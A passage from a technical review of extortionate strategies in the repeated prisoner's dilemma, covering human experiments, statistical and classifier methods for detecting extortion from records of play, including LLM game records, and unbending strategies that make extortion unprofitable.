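Hilbe and colleagues classed a central player as an extortioner if the player cooperated at least 10 per cent less than the partners did and the least cooperative partner ended up with less than the most cooperative one. One of the 17 central players with fixed partners met both conditions, compared with 13 of the 29 who could replace their partners. These 13 cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds and averaged 2.71 points, while their partners cooperated in 59 per cent and averaged 1.61. In the other 16 groups with replacement,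 central players and partners both averaged 2.21.

The extortioners' behaviour, unlike a ZD strategy, depended on how far through each ten-round block they were. They cooperated in 44 per cent of the first five rounds and 30 per cent of the last five. They may have been setting a friendlier tone at the start of each block and then taking advantage of it, although Hilbe and colleagues' data don't show their intentions.

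The threat of replacement makes refusal riskier for the partner and less harmful to the extortioner. A partner who earns 1.61 points loses 0.61 by switching to permanent mutual defection, but all 1.61 by being replaced. The extortioner has to endure a refusal for ten rounds at most. The few partners who tried to resist were soon replaced, and many of the replaced students said in questionnaires that they regretted their early moves. Still, 16 of the 29 central players did not become extortioners, even though they had the power to exploit others.

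### When partners can see the rate of cooperation

D'Arcangelo and colleagues gave one side an advantage through the rules of the game. In their experiment, 112 students at the University of Trento played the trust game described earlier, in which mutual cooperation paid 4. Extortion succeeded only when partners could see the stronger player's overall rate of cooperation. To extort, the stronger player had to cooperate at least 25 per cent of the time, because below that rate partners did better by defecting.

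Most potential extortioners did not demand as much as they could. When they had to commit in advance to a cooperation rate that partners could see, 52 per cent chose to cooperate three quarters of the time. Their median payoff was 4.14, compared with 3.80 when partners saw only the last move. When the players chose their moves round by round, the medians were 3.84 and 3.65. Commitment may have made extortion more successful, but all the students played the committed version second, so practice may have helped too.

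Partners were very tolerant. None of those whose play D'Arcangelo and colleagues could classify insisted on full cooperation when the cooperation rate was visible. The most common rule was to cooperate with anyone who cooperated at least half the time. Between 17 and 28 per cent, depending on the version, accepted a rate of 25 per cent, which leaves the partner with almost none of the gain. By comparison, rarely more than 10 per cent of people accept the least favourable offers in ultimatum games.

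Changing partners probably contributed to this tolerance. Each player met someone new in every round, so a player who refused took the whole loss immediately, while other players got most of the benefit if the opponent then behaved better. When the same two parties negotiate repeatedly, the one who refuses is more likely to benefit from refusing.

Attempts to extort were common even where they couldn't succeed. When partners saw only the last move, about half to two thirds of the players in the stronger role still cooperated at a rate that counts as extortionate. That share overstates the number of determined extortioners, because it includes even players who defected just once in 20 rounds. But D'Arcangelo and colleagues argue persuasively that cooperation can break down because one side is trying for a better share, not only because players are impatient or misunderstand each other.

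### When refusal is worth its price

None of these experiments shows an extortioner offering better terms because a partner refused. The programs could not change their strategies, the players competing for a bonus did not want to change theirs, and the central players could find other partners. The experiments do show that refusal can make extortion unprofitable. Based on the German results, anyone choosing between the two types of program would pick a generous one. Refusal can therefore matter even against a program that never adapts, if its owner reviews the results and may replace it.

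A player's expected gain from refusing depends on how likely the other side is to change. Against the strong extortioner in a 60-round game, a student gets 1.91 points a round by accepting fully, 1 under mutual defection and 3 under a fair deal. A student who refuses for ten rounds loses about 9 points compared with accepting from the start. If the refusal leads to a fair deal for the remaining 50 rounds, the student gains about 55 points over those rounds. If it doesn't, the student can accept from then on. Ignoring the few rounds of adjustment, refusing is worthwhile if the student sees at least a one-in-six chance that it will work.

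In a 500-round game, the same ten-round test is worthwhile even if the chance that the opponent will adapt is only about one in 60. The longer the relationship, the more worthwhile it is to find out whether the other side will adapt, but the more a player also loses by continuing to refuse if it won't. The students who thought they might be facing a person had some reason to test their opponent, while those who knew they faced a fixed program had almost none.

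The calculation also assumes that the refuser can hurt the extortioner for long enough. A partner has little leverage if the extortioner can replace them after ten rounds, or if they can't affect the prize the extortioner actually wants.

### People who negotiate with AI agents

The results from Wang and colleagues are the most relevant to people facing an AI negotiator. They suggest that a company's description of its agent can affect the terms people accept. If a manufacturer tells suppliers that a fixed program sets its terms, suppliers may stop resisting an unequal split that they would reject from a human buyer. The manufacturer would have a reason to say this even if it were untrue. A supplier should therefore ask who can change the program and how often they review it, because a refusal may affect the next version even if it has no effect on the current one.

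This applies less clearly to current AI agents, which can respond to complaints, explain themselves and change their terms during a conversation. People may or may not treat such an agent more like a person than like the programs in these experiments. The long games had 500 rounds, which is plausible for automated orders between firms but far more than most people would play in a salary negotiation or a purchase. In the 60-round games, knowing about the program did not give extortion a significant advantage.

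The replacement experiment is relevant whenever an agent's owner can easily switch suppliers or workers, whether the negotiator is human or not. The bonus experiment suggests that the tournaments' lesson about rewarding an agent for beating the other side also applies to human negotiators. None of the five experiments shows how an AI agent would respond to extortion, because the players facing it were always people.

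## Detecting extortion from the record of play

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who wants to refuse an extortioner without punishing honest partners has to tell them apart using only the moves so far. Some defences work the same way against everyone and need no detection. For players who do need it, Knight and colleagues, who ran a tournament of 204 strategies in which Extort-2 finished near the bottom, devised a test that works on any player's record, however complicated the player's rule.

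### From a record to an extortion factor

With the usual payoffs, a memory-one strategy is extortionate exactly when

p₁ = (2(p₂ + p₃) + 1)/3, p₄ = 0 and p₂ + p₃ < 1.

These conditions describe a triangular piece of a plane. Extort-2 lies on it, because (2(1/2 + 1/3) + 1)/3 is 8/9. Probabilities estimated from a record almost never satisfy an equation exactly, so Knight and colleagues measure how far they are from the plane:

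1. Count how often X cooperated after each of the four outcomes, which gives estimates of p₁ to p₄.
2. Form the adjusted vector p̃ = (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄).
3. Find the α and β that bring α(2, −1, 4, 0) + β(2, 4, −1, 0) as close as possible to p̃. The two lists are X's and Y's surpluses in CC, CD, DC and DD.
4. Read off the extortion factor as χ = −β/α. Square the four remaining differences and add them up to get the squared error.

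A factor above 1 with a small squared error is grounds for suspicion. Knight and colleagues leave open how small the error has to be.

Their example is a 20-round match between Extort-2 and a player that alternates between cooperation and defection.

| Last round | Extort-2's true probability | Cooperated in the record | Nearest extortionate strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.89 | 2 of 2 | 0.85 |
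| CD | 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 0.30 |
| DC | 0.33 | 3 of 8 | 0.475 |
| DD | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The record doesn't meet the exact definition, because the second and third estimates imply that p₁ should be 0.72, but the observed value is 1. So the standard example of an extortioner doesn't look like one after 20 rounds. The projection, which gives the last column, produces a factor of 1.94 and a squared error of 0.04, close to the truth.

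That accuracy is partly luck, because only two rounds followed mutual cooperation. If X had defected in one of them and the other counts had stayed the same, the estimated factor would have been about 10, with a squared error of only 0.02. A small error therefore doesn't mean the estimated factor is reliable.

### How well it works on long records

To get good estimates, Knight and colleagues reran Stewart and Plotkin's tournament with matches of 2,000 rounds, each repeated 60 times. Extort-2's average squared error was about zero. They then compared measured and theoretical factors for 16 strategies in the larger tournament, including these:

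| Strategy | Measured χ | Theoretical χ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extort-2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| ZD-Extort-4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Joss (TFT with occasional unprovoked defections) | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.00 |
| ZD-SET-2 (an equalizer) | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.07 |
| ZDGTFT-2 (generous) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 16.00 | 16.00 | 1.24 |

The measured and theoretical values agree almost perfectly, but this is a weak check for strategies that are not extortionate, because their theoretical χ is the same projection applied to the known probabilities. The method gives WSLS a χ of 16, although WSLS does not enforce that factor. Only its large squared error shows that it is not extortionate, and most of that error comes from its cooperation after mutual defection, which an extortioner never does. ZDGTFT-2 enforces a factor of 2 around the baseline R, but the method reports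 0.89 because it assumes the baseline P.

The method also needs a threshold somewhat above 1, so that it doesn't flag honest players who make occasional mistakes. TFT lies on the edge of the plane, with a factor of exactly 1. A TFT player who makes the wrong move 5 per cent of the time has the vector (0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05), which projects to a factor of 1.06 with a squared error of 0.004. The player who cheats one time in five has a factor of 1.59 with a squared error of 0.002. That player doesn't enforce a fixed ratio, but a partner would probably still want to know about the cheating.

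### Outcomes that never occur

Many records lack at least one of the four outcomes of a round, so the player's probability of cooperating after a missing outcome is unknown. Knight and colleagues fill each gap with the player's overall rate of cooperation. They also suggest measuring a player in a noisy setting, where all four outcomes eventually occur.

The gaps matter most when the victim gives in completely. If Y always cooperates, a record of Extort-2 contains only CC and DC. Extort-2 cooperates in three quarters of the rounds, so the method fills in 3/4 for the two missing probabilities, although their true values are 1/2 and 0. In a long match, the projection then gives a factor of 1.22 and a squared error of 0.58, which makes the extortioner look nearly harmless against the opponent it gains most from.

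This also weakens Knight and colleagues' conclusion that the top scorers in their tournament recognise extortion and adapt to it. They based that conclusion on how much those strategies' squared errors varied between opponents. TFT's error also varies widely, averaging 0.77, even though TFT never changes its rule and that rule has an error of zero. Against a cooperative opponent, TFT's record contains only mutual cooperation, so the method fills in 1 for the other three probabilities and gives TFT the same error as always cooperate, 1.24. A large error may therefore only mean that both players cooperated throughout the match. The trained strategies may well adapt to their opponents, but the spread of errors doesn't establish it.

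Uncertainty about the other side's strategy can sometimes help players reach cooperation. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) study players who see a limited number of moves, use Bayesian reasoning to infer the strategy behind them, and choose their own strategy in response. They argue that such players can move from full defection to cooperation supported by win-stay-lose-shift if cooperating sacrifices little payoff and the observations leave enough uncertainty.

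### Telling Extort-2 from an honest partner

Y can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by asking only whether X is more likely to be Extort-2 or an honest partner who makes a mistake in 5 per cent of moves. X's moves after Y cooperates distinguish the two types more clearly than X's reactions to defection, because an honest partner may either retaliate or forgive. The figures below are calculated from the two sets of probabilities, not from experiments.

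Suppose Y starts with even odds that X is playing Extort-2 rather than being an honest partner, and wants odds of 20 to 1 before accusing X. After mutual cooperation, Extort-2 defects 1 time in 9 and the honest partner 1 time in 20. Each defection therefore multiplies the odds of extortion by (1/9)/(1/20), or 2.2, and each cooperation multiplies them by (8/9)/(19/20), or 0.94. In 100 rounds that follow mutual cooperation, Extort-2 typically defects 11 times, which brings the odds to about 18 to 1, so Y needs about 100 of these rounds.

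X's next move after defecting against a cooperating Y is far more informative. Extort-2 then cooperates 1 time in 3, and the honest partner 19 times in 20. Another defection multiplies the odds that X is playing Extort-2 by (2/3)/(1/20), or 13.3, while a return to cooperation multiplies them by 0.35. Two or three such observations are enough on average to tell the two apart.

In a typical match, X might cooperate eight times after mutual cooperation and then defect. The odds of extortion are then only 1.3 to 1. If X defects again although Y has kept cooperating, they rise to 17 to 1, and a third defection in a row raises them to 232 to 1. An extortioner usually doesn't cooperate in the round after it defects.

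An extortioner can't reliably cooperate after a one-sided gain without giving up its demand. In an endless game, the limits on φ mean that it does so at most (χ + 4)/(4χ + 1) of the time, which is 79 per cent for an extortion factor χ of 1.5, 67 per cent for 2 and 54 per cent for 3. Only an extortioner with a factor below about 1.09 could match the honest partner's 95 per cent.

Y could turn this into a rule by accusing X after a set number of consecutive defections. The table assumes that the match begins with mutual cooperation and that Y keeps cooperating until the accusation.

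| Accuse X after | Average wait with Extort-2 | Average wait before a false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 defection | 9 rounds | 20 rounds |
| 2 in a row | 15 rounds | 420 rounds |
| 3 in a row | 24 rounds | 8,420 rounds |

Waiting for the second defection costs Y six more rounds and makes false accusations 21 times rarer.

Such a rule is easy to exploit once X knows it. If Y accuses only after three defections in a row, X can defect twice, cooperate once and repeat. X then averages 4.33 and Y averages 1, the most unequal split that extortion can approach. Y is safer keeping a running total of the odds, because each cycle of this pattern multiplies them by about 10.

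The test can misclassify strategies other than these two. WSLS and PSO Gambler Mem1 both keep defecting against a steady cooperator after a mistake, so Y would take either for an extortioner. The projection method would also flag PSO Gambler Mem1, because its four probabilities project to a factor of 16 with a squared error of only 0.07. The warning is still useful in both cases, even though the label is wrong, because Y is being exploited until another mistake ends the run of defections.

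The chance that a partner is an extortioner also depends on how common extortioners are. If only one partner in twenty is an extortioner, a record of play that is 20 times as likely to come from an extortioner as from anyone else raises that chance to about one half.

### What each mistake costs

How sure Y should be depends on what happens after a wrong decision. These are Y's average payoffs per round if the honest partner plays TFT:

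| | Honest partner | Extort-2, would concede a fair deal | Extort-2, never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Y keeps cooperating** | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| **Y refuses for good** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Y loses 2 points a round by punishing an honest partner. By tolerating an extortioner, Y loses 0.75 points a round if the extortioner would have conceded, and nothing if it wouldn't have. If Y is certain that an extortioner would concede at once, refusal raises Y's expected score when the odds of extortion are above 2.7 to 1. If the chance of a concession is only three in four, the odds must be above 8 to 1. If it is below five in eight, permanent refusal lowers Y's expected score even when Y is certain of extortion.

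A temporary refusal limits the damage from a false accusation. If Y wrongly defects on a TFT partner for ten rounds and then returns to cooperation, each loses 19 points in total. Y's own losses understate the harm when an honest partner always cooperates, because Y's refusal cuts the partner's payoff from 3 points a round to 0 while raising Y's to 5. Y would therefore never learn from its own results that the accusation was false.

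### How an extortioner can stay hidden

The simplest way for an extortioner to make detection harder is to demand less. McAvoy and colleagues report that the mild extortioner German students faced played (0.857, 0, 0.786, 0). The table compares this strategy with the strong extortioner, with Extort-2 and with an even milder strategy, (0.931, 0, 0.897, 0). It gives the calculated average number of observations needed for odds of 20 to 1 favoring each strategy over the same honest partner.

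| Extortion factor | Using only rounds after CC | Using only rounds after DC | Using all rounds, if Y always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (strong program) | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 (Extort-2) | 101 | 2 | 8 |
| 1.5 (mild program) | 48 | 18 | 39 |
| 1.2 | 880 | 129 | 620 |

A student who always cooperated could have identified the mild extortioner in a 60-round game, but only after about 40 rounds. An extortion factor of 1.2 would go undetected in most relationships. It also does little harm, since a fully cooperative partner still averages 2.79 points per round.

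An extortioner can also build trust before extorting. Suppose X cooperates for 100 rounds and then switches to Extort-2. By then the odds favour honesty by about 770 to 1, and Y needs about 26 rounds of extortion, instead of 8, to reverse them. The projection method has the same weakness because it pools the whole record. Y can discard old rounds, but then has fewer observations to judge by. X's good record with other partners may not help Y either, because those partners may be copies of X that it recognises, as Adami and Hintze's tagged players recognise their own copies.

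Even with a perfect record of play, Y can't tell whether X is extorting it without knowing what the outcomes are worth to both sides, because the same moves can be extortionate under one set of payoffs and fair under another. A supplier who sees a manufacturer pay late one month in four would have to know both firms' margins to say whether the terms were extortionate. The test of what X does after a one-sided gain doesn't use the payoffs, but both sides must agree on what counts as a defection.

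Short relationships leave too little evidence of any kind to detect extortion. If Extort-2 opens with cooperation and its partner always cooperates, it has a 35 per cent chance of not defecting in the first ten rounds. The extortioner described earlier that opens with defection but never breaks off mutual cooperation is even harder to detect. Knight and colleagues expect that it would take many rounds to identify some players with any confidence.

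### Classifiers trained to name a strategy

Recent work on language models uses machine learning to decide which known strategy a record resembles. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers to tell apart artificial records of always cooperate, always defect, TFT and WSLS. When 5 per cent of moves were wrong, the best classifier, an LSTM (a neural network that reads a sequence in order), was about 94 per cent accurate. They applied the LSTM to ten-round games between language models and kept only the labels it gave a probability above 0.9.

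Those labels may be unreliable. In their results, Huynh and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 405B as playing mostly like win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), but in their conclusion they say it often defaults to always defecting. They also acknowledge that ten rounds may be too few and that four strategies may not cover what the models do.

A follow-up with several of the same researchers tested the method more thoroughly. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, trained an LSTM on about 258,000 artificial ten-round records of the same four strategies, with errors in either none or 5 per cent of the moves. They tested it on records it had not seen:

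| Errors in the test records | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None or 5%, as in training | 98.5% |
| 10% | 93.6% |
| 20% | 81.1% |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The artificial players faced opponents who moved at random, so all four outcomes were likely. Partners who steadily cooperate produce far less informative records, so accuracy against them would probably be lower.

Han and colleagues deal with part of this problem by checking the rules directly before they use the network. They report every rule that fits all ten moves. For instance, always-cooperate, TFT and WSLS all fit ten rounds of mutual cooperation. They use the network to pick from the full set of rules only when none fits.

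The real games came from five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, each playing against itself. Most of these games matched none of the four rules exactly, including 94.6 per cent of the records labelled TFT and 97.1 per cent of those labelled WSLS. Han and colleagues therefore treat a label as a sign that the record resembles a strategy, and say that a ten-round record can't establish which strategy a model is using.

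Neither team trained or tested its classifier on an extortionate strategy. A network with only four possible labels must give an extortioner one of those four, and high accuracy on them does not show how often the method would mistake an honest partner for an extortioner. A useful test would add extortioners with several extortion factors, give the honest players the same error rate, and pair both with partners who mostly cooperate.

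Simpler labelling schemes are no better suited to detecting extortion. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) classifies language-model agents by rates such as how often they retaliate, forgive or make the move that TFT or WSLS would make. None of these rates isolates what a player does after a one-sided gain, the most informative observation in the comparison with Extort-2. *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022) takes a more promising approach that doesn't start from a list of named strategies. It groups human players by their actions and then infers each group's memory-one strategy. Such estimates could be used directly in Knight and colleagues' projection, although pooling players might hide a single extortioner among them.

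A language model might also detect extortion itself. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) separates two abilities the model would need: inferring useful information about an opponent from past moves, and using that information when someone supplies it. Its tests use a repeated game of hide-and-seek, so they don't measure whether a model can recognise extortion.

Correctly recognizing extortion doesn't by itself lead a player to resist it. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a programmed player that infers its opponent's strategy from the moves so far, then plays the best response to the most likely one. If such a player correctly identified a fixed Extort-2 and looked far enough ahead, it would cooperate in every round and accept the smaller share.

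## Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

To resist extortion, Y can use the same fixed rule with everyone, one under which X earns less the more it demands. Chen and Fu call such rules unbending strategies. Y doesn't have to detect extortion before using one. Chen and Fu reverse Press and Dyson's setup by fixing the partner's strategy and asking how the extortioner would adapt.

### Two conditions

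Suppose X plays an extortionate ZD strategy with factor χ and scale φ, and Y plays a fixed memory-one strategy (q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄), with Y's own move first. Y's strategy is unbending if two things hold for every χ above 1:

1. X's average payoff does not depend on φ.
2. X's average payoff falls as χ rises.

The first condition stops X from making up its losses another way. The scale φ can still change where the payoffs fall on the enforced line. For example, if Y plays generous TFT and forgives one defection in four, Extort-2 averages 2.46 with its usual φ of 1/18 and 2.54 with a φ of 1/9. The second condition means X does best by lowering χ towards 1, where it plays like TFT and the two split the gains equally.

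Generous TFT does not meet the first condition, but every extortioner averages less than 3 against this version of it. A strategy can therefore make extortion unprofitable without being unbending in the strict sense.

### The four classes

Chen and Fu (2022), in *Outlearning Extortioners by Fair-minded Unbending Strategies*, sort these strategies into four classes and derive the exact limits of each. For the usual payoffs they are:

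| Class | Form | Further limits |
|---|---|---|
| A | q₁ = 1, q₃ = 0 | 3/19 < q₂ < 1 and 0 < q₄ ≤ 2(1 − q₂)(19q₂ − 3)/(3q₂² − q₂ + 30) |
| B | q₂ = q₃ = 0 | None exist with these payoffs |
| C | q₁ = q₂ = q₃ | 1/3 < q₁ < 1 and 0 < q₄ < (3q₁ − 1)(1 − q₁)/(5 − 3q₁) |
| D | q₄ = 1 − 3q₁ + 2(q₂ + q₃) | q₄ > 0 and 5q₁ > 2 + 3q₂ + 2q₃ |

A class A player always cooperates after mutual cooperation and always defects after exploiting the partner. It cooperates some of the time after being exploited (with probability q₂) and only occasionally after mutual defection (q₄). PSO Gambler, with (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), is in this class because a q₂ of 0.52 allows a q₄ of up to 0.22. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) has the same form, but it never cooperates after being exploited, so its q₂ of 0 is below the class's limit. The extortioner X's average payoff against WSLS rises with the extortion factor χ, from 2.25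 at χ = 2 towards 2.67. WSLS is unbending only in games where T + S is less than 2P.

Class C players cooperate with one probability after mutual defection and another, q₁, after any other outcome. Because q₁ is below 1, they sometimes defect on a partner who has cooperated.

The formula for class D is a rearrangement of the test for whether a strategy is zero-determinant (ZD). The class contains every ZD strategy with a factor above 1 and a baseline above P, including the generous strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4).

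An unbending strategy can still exploit cooperative partners. For example, the ZD strategy with a factor of 2 and a baseline of 2 can take the form (7/8, 0, 7/8, 1/8). It belongs to class D, so extorting it is unprofitable, but against a partner who always cooperates, it averages 3.25 while the partner averages 2.63. An agent that wants to resist extortion and still deal fairly should choose an unbending strategy with q₁ = 1, either a class A strategy or a generous ZD strategy.

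### What the extortioner earns

The generous case is the easiest to work out, because both players enforce a line. The extortioner X enforces x̄ − 1 = χ(ȳ − 1). A generous defender Y with a factor of 2 enforces 3 − ȳ = 2(3 − x̄). Only one pair of averages satisfies both equations:

x̄ = (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1)  
ȳ = (2χ + 1)/(2χ − 1)

When X raises χ, its line tilts further in its favour and crosses Y's line at a point where both players earn less. The table compares these payoffs with those against a partner who gives in by always cooperating and against PSO Gambler, whose payoffs follow from Chen and Fu's formula for class A. Each pair lists X's average first.

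| Extortion factor χ | Partner gives in | Generous ZD, factor 2 | PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31, 2.54 | 2.50, 2.00 | 2.14, 1.76 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 | 1.99, 1.50 |
| 4 | 3.86, 1.71 | 2.14, 1.29 | 1.88, 1.22 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.05, 1.11 | 1.84, 1.08 |
| Limit as χ grows | 4.33, 1.00 | 2.00, 1.00 | 1.82, 1.00 |

The extortioner still finishes ahead of both defenders by exactly the ratio it chose, but it earns less than the 3 points it could have had from a fair deal. Chen and colleagues attribute PSO Gambler's success against extortioners on a grid to this shortfall.

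X can't avoid the loss by switching from extortion to another form of exploitation, because no strategy averages more than 3 against the generous defender. If X did average more than 3, the linear relation Y enforces between their payoffs would put Y above 3 too, and the two averages can't add up to more than 6.

### The price of resisting

Resisting lowers the defender's score as well as X's. Against an extortion factor of 2, the generous defender earns 0.58 points a round less than it would by giving in, and X earns 1.17 less. At a factor of 10, the defender earns 0.21 less and X earns 2.07 less.

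If X eventually concedes a fair deal, the generous defender, Y, then gets 0.75 more per round than it would have by giving in, so Y comes out ahead if the fair deal lasts at least 0.8 times as long as the standoff. X loses 0.67 per round by holding out instead of conceding and would gain 0.5 per round if Y gave in, so X's victory would have to last 1.3 times as long as the standoff to make up the loss. If Y always defected instead, the fair deal would have to last 1.7 times as long as the standoff for Y to come out ahead, and X's victory would have to last 4 times as long for X to recover its losses. Y therefore loses less during a standoff with the generous defence than by always defecting, but it puts less pressure on X.

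Y can choose a larger generous factor to raise its own score, but this puts less pressure on X. Against Extort-2, a factor of 1.5 gives X 2 points and Y 1.5. A factor of 4 gives X 2.71 and Y 1.86, so both lose less from the standoff and X has less reason to end it. As the factor approaches 1, Y's strategy approaches TFT and both scores fall toward 1.

### The same rule with an honest partner

Both defenders always continue mutual cooperation, so they earn 3 a round with any partner who also keeps cooperating. They differ in how they handle mistakes.

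Suppose an honest partner who plays TFT defects once by accident. The generous strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) usually retaliates, TFT copies the retaliation, and the two take turns defecting until the defender forgives. This takes 15 rounds on average, counting the mistake, and the partner loses 5 points and the defender 10. With PSO Gambler as the defender, the disruption lasts only about 10 rounds, but most of them are mutual defection, so the partner loses 14 points and PSO Gambler 19.

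If the honest partner always cooperates, the generous strategy returns to mutual cooperation within two rounds of the mistake. PSO Gambler forgives about half the time. Otherwise it retaliates and then keeps exploiting the partner, as it does after its own mistakes. PSO Gambler punishes extortion more severely, but the generous strategy is better for an agent that expects mostly honest partners.

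According to *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, two class A players cooperate fully with each other, as do two generous ZD players, and rare mistakes reduce their cooperation only in proportion to how often the mistakes occur.

### How an extortioner learns to concede

Chen and Fu model an extortioner that gradually changes its extortion factor, χ, in whatever direction raises its own payoff. Against an unbending player, lowering χ always raises that payoff, so χ falls until the extortioner plays like tit-for-tat.

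X can be slow to reach a fair split if it starts with a high χ. Against the generous defender, a small increase in χ lowers X's score by 2/(2χ − 1)² points per unit of χ. This slope is 0.22 at a factor of 2 but less than 0.006 at a factor of 10, where X already earns close to the minimum of 2 and gains almost nothing by demanding slightly less. If X adjusts χ at a speed proportional to this slope, it takes about 260 times as long to reach a fair split from a factor of 10 as from a factor of 2. An extortioner that occasionally tried a much lower demand would find the fair split sooner.

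### Steering other adaptive opponents

*Steering control* also covers opponents that do not start as extortioners. The opponent and the defender play the donation game, with benefit b and cost c. The opponent uses a reactive strategy, cooperating with probability p₁ after the defender cooperates and p₂ after the defender defects. It learns by adjusting both probabilities to raise its own payoff while the defender's strategy stays fixed.

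Class D defenders always succeed. Wherever the learner starts, its payoff rises with p₁, so it ends up always returning cooperation. If the defender is a generous ZD player, p₂ then stops mattering because neither player defects any more. If the defender's baseline is between P and R, the learner keeps raising p₂ until it cooperates unconditionally, which lets the defender take the larger share.

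With class A defenders, the result depends partly on whether cooperating is the learner's best option. Cooperating is the best option against every class A defender if b/c is at least the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.62. If b/c is lower, always defecting can be more profitable against a defender that cooperates too readily after mutual defection.

A learner that moves in small steps may not find the best option. Take b = 3 and c = 1, a ratio well above the golden ratio, and the defender (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4). Always defecting earns the learner 1.29, while returning cooperation earns 2. Suppose the learner never cooperates after the defender defects, and cooperates with probability p₁ after the defender cooperates. If p₁ starts below 1/5, each small increase lowers the learner's payoff, so it drifts towards always defecting. If p₁ starts above 1/5, the learner drifts towards cooperation.

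In this example, the learner's payoff dips by only 0.013 points before it starts to climb, so a learner that takes larger steps or experiments a little could easily get past the dip. The defender can also remove the dip by forgiving less. If q₄ is 1/6 or lower, the learner reaches cooperation from any starting point.

The usual payoffs do not form a donation game, so the golden ratio doesn't apply to them directly. But there is still an incentive to cooperate, because always defecting earns 1.81 against PSO Gambler and 1.89 against the generous defender, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

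### When both sides adapt

A defender that learns may stop resisting extortion. Miyagawa and colleagues' proof implies that, against an extortioner whose strategy is fixed, a defender never lowers its payoff by cooperating more readily after any outcome. A defender that adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff therefore becomes more and more forgiving.

Chen and Fu examine a contest between a learner and a class A defender, using a parameter ω to set how fast each adjusts. The learner's rate is proportional to 1 − ω and the defender's to ω. When ω is close to 0, the defender is effectively fixed and steers the learner. When ω is close to 1, the learner is effectively fixed, as in Press and Dyson's original setting. In between, each side's best move keeps changing as the other adapts. The faster side gains immediately but may leave the slower side with more influence in the long run. Hilbe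 and colleagues found the same advantage for the slower side in two evolving populations.

Chen and Fu report that even fast-learning defenders bring about fairness and cooperation as long as they remain unbending to some degree. The result depends heavily on that condition. Their class A defender adjusts only q₂ and q₄. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and always defects after exploiting its partner, so part of its commitment is built into the model. A defender free to change all four probabilities might give in to extortion.

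Machine learning has produced the opposite case, in which only the victim responds naively. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents that took their partner's learning into account trained against naive learners and found policies that closely resembled ZD extortion. The same game can therefore reward extortion or fairness, depending on which player can exploit the other.

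### Extortioners who do not respond

X has an incentive to concede only if it cares about its own payoff. An extortioner that wants to be ahead gains by demanding more. Its lead over the generous defender is 2(χ − 1)/(2χ − 1), which rises from 0.67 at χ = 2 to 0.95 at χ = 10, although both players earn less. A purchasing agent rewarded for beating its suppliers would therefore respond to this defence by demanding more. The players who competed for a bonus in Becks and Milinski's experiment had a similar reason not to concede.

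X also has to be able to change its strategy, and it needs enough rounds to learn that changing would help. Twenty rounds are too few for X to reliably detect that it would gain 0.67 points a round by switching from Extort-2 to a fair deal.

If X never changes its strategy, the defender loses points by resisting in every round. A hostile X can do more damage than an extortioner. Against a partner who always defects, the generous defender averages 0.78 points and PSO Gambler 0.80, both less than they would get with no deal. The defender can limit this loss by switching to permanent defection after X defects many times in a row. This doesn't weaken the defence, because X then gets 1 point instead of nearly 2, but the run of defections has to be long enough that honest mistakes rarely trigger the switch.

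### Two committed players

Choosing which strategy to commit to is itself a game. Suppose X either plays Extort-2 or deals fairly, and Y either always cooperates or uses the generous defence. X's average payoff is listed first.

| | Y always cooperates | Y defends |
|---|---|---|
| **X extorts** | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| **X deals fairly** | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |

Y does better by giving in if X is sure to extort, and X does better by dealing fairly if Y is sure to defend. Both outcomes are equilibria, and each player prefers the one in which the other gives way. If both commit before learning what the other has done, they end up with 2.33 and 1.67, and neither gets what it hoped to gain by committing. Two committed extortioners would do even worse.

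Chen and Fu compare the extortioner's decision to an ultimatum game in which X can make an unfair offer that hurts both sides or a fair one that both sides accept. Either player may be the one issuing the ultimatum, depending on whose commitment the other believes.

The risk that Y will defend can be enough to deter X. Extort-2 averages less than a fair deal if the chance of meeting a defender is above 3 in 7, or 43 per cent. The threshold falls to a third if the defenders are PSO Gamblers, which punish more severely. Greedier extortioners gain more from partners who give in, so deterring them takes more defenders, up to 57 per cent if all the defenders use the generous strategy. A supplier therefore benefits when other suppliers resist, even if it would give in itself.

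### What makes the defence credible

Defenders are vulnerable because the extortioner, X, knows that the defender, Y, could earn more by giving in, and X can wait if it expects Y to do so. Chen and Fu acknowledge that defenders may abandon their resistance too soon, and cite experiments in which people did so when the extortioner could win a bonus or replace them.

Y's one advantage in the contest is that defending does not lower its payoff when X deals fairly. In the table, Y then gets 3 whether or not it defends. Y can therefore adopt the defence before it knows anything about its partner, and it has no reason to reconsider until someone makes an unfair demand. Extort-2, by contrast, gives up potential gains whenever it meets a partner who insists on equal terms.

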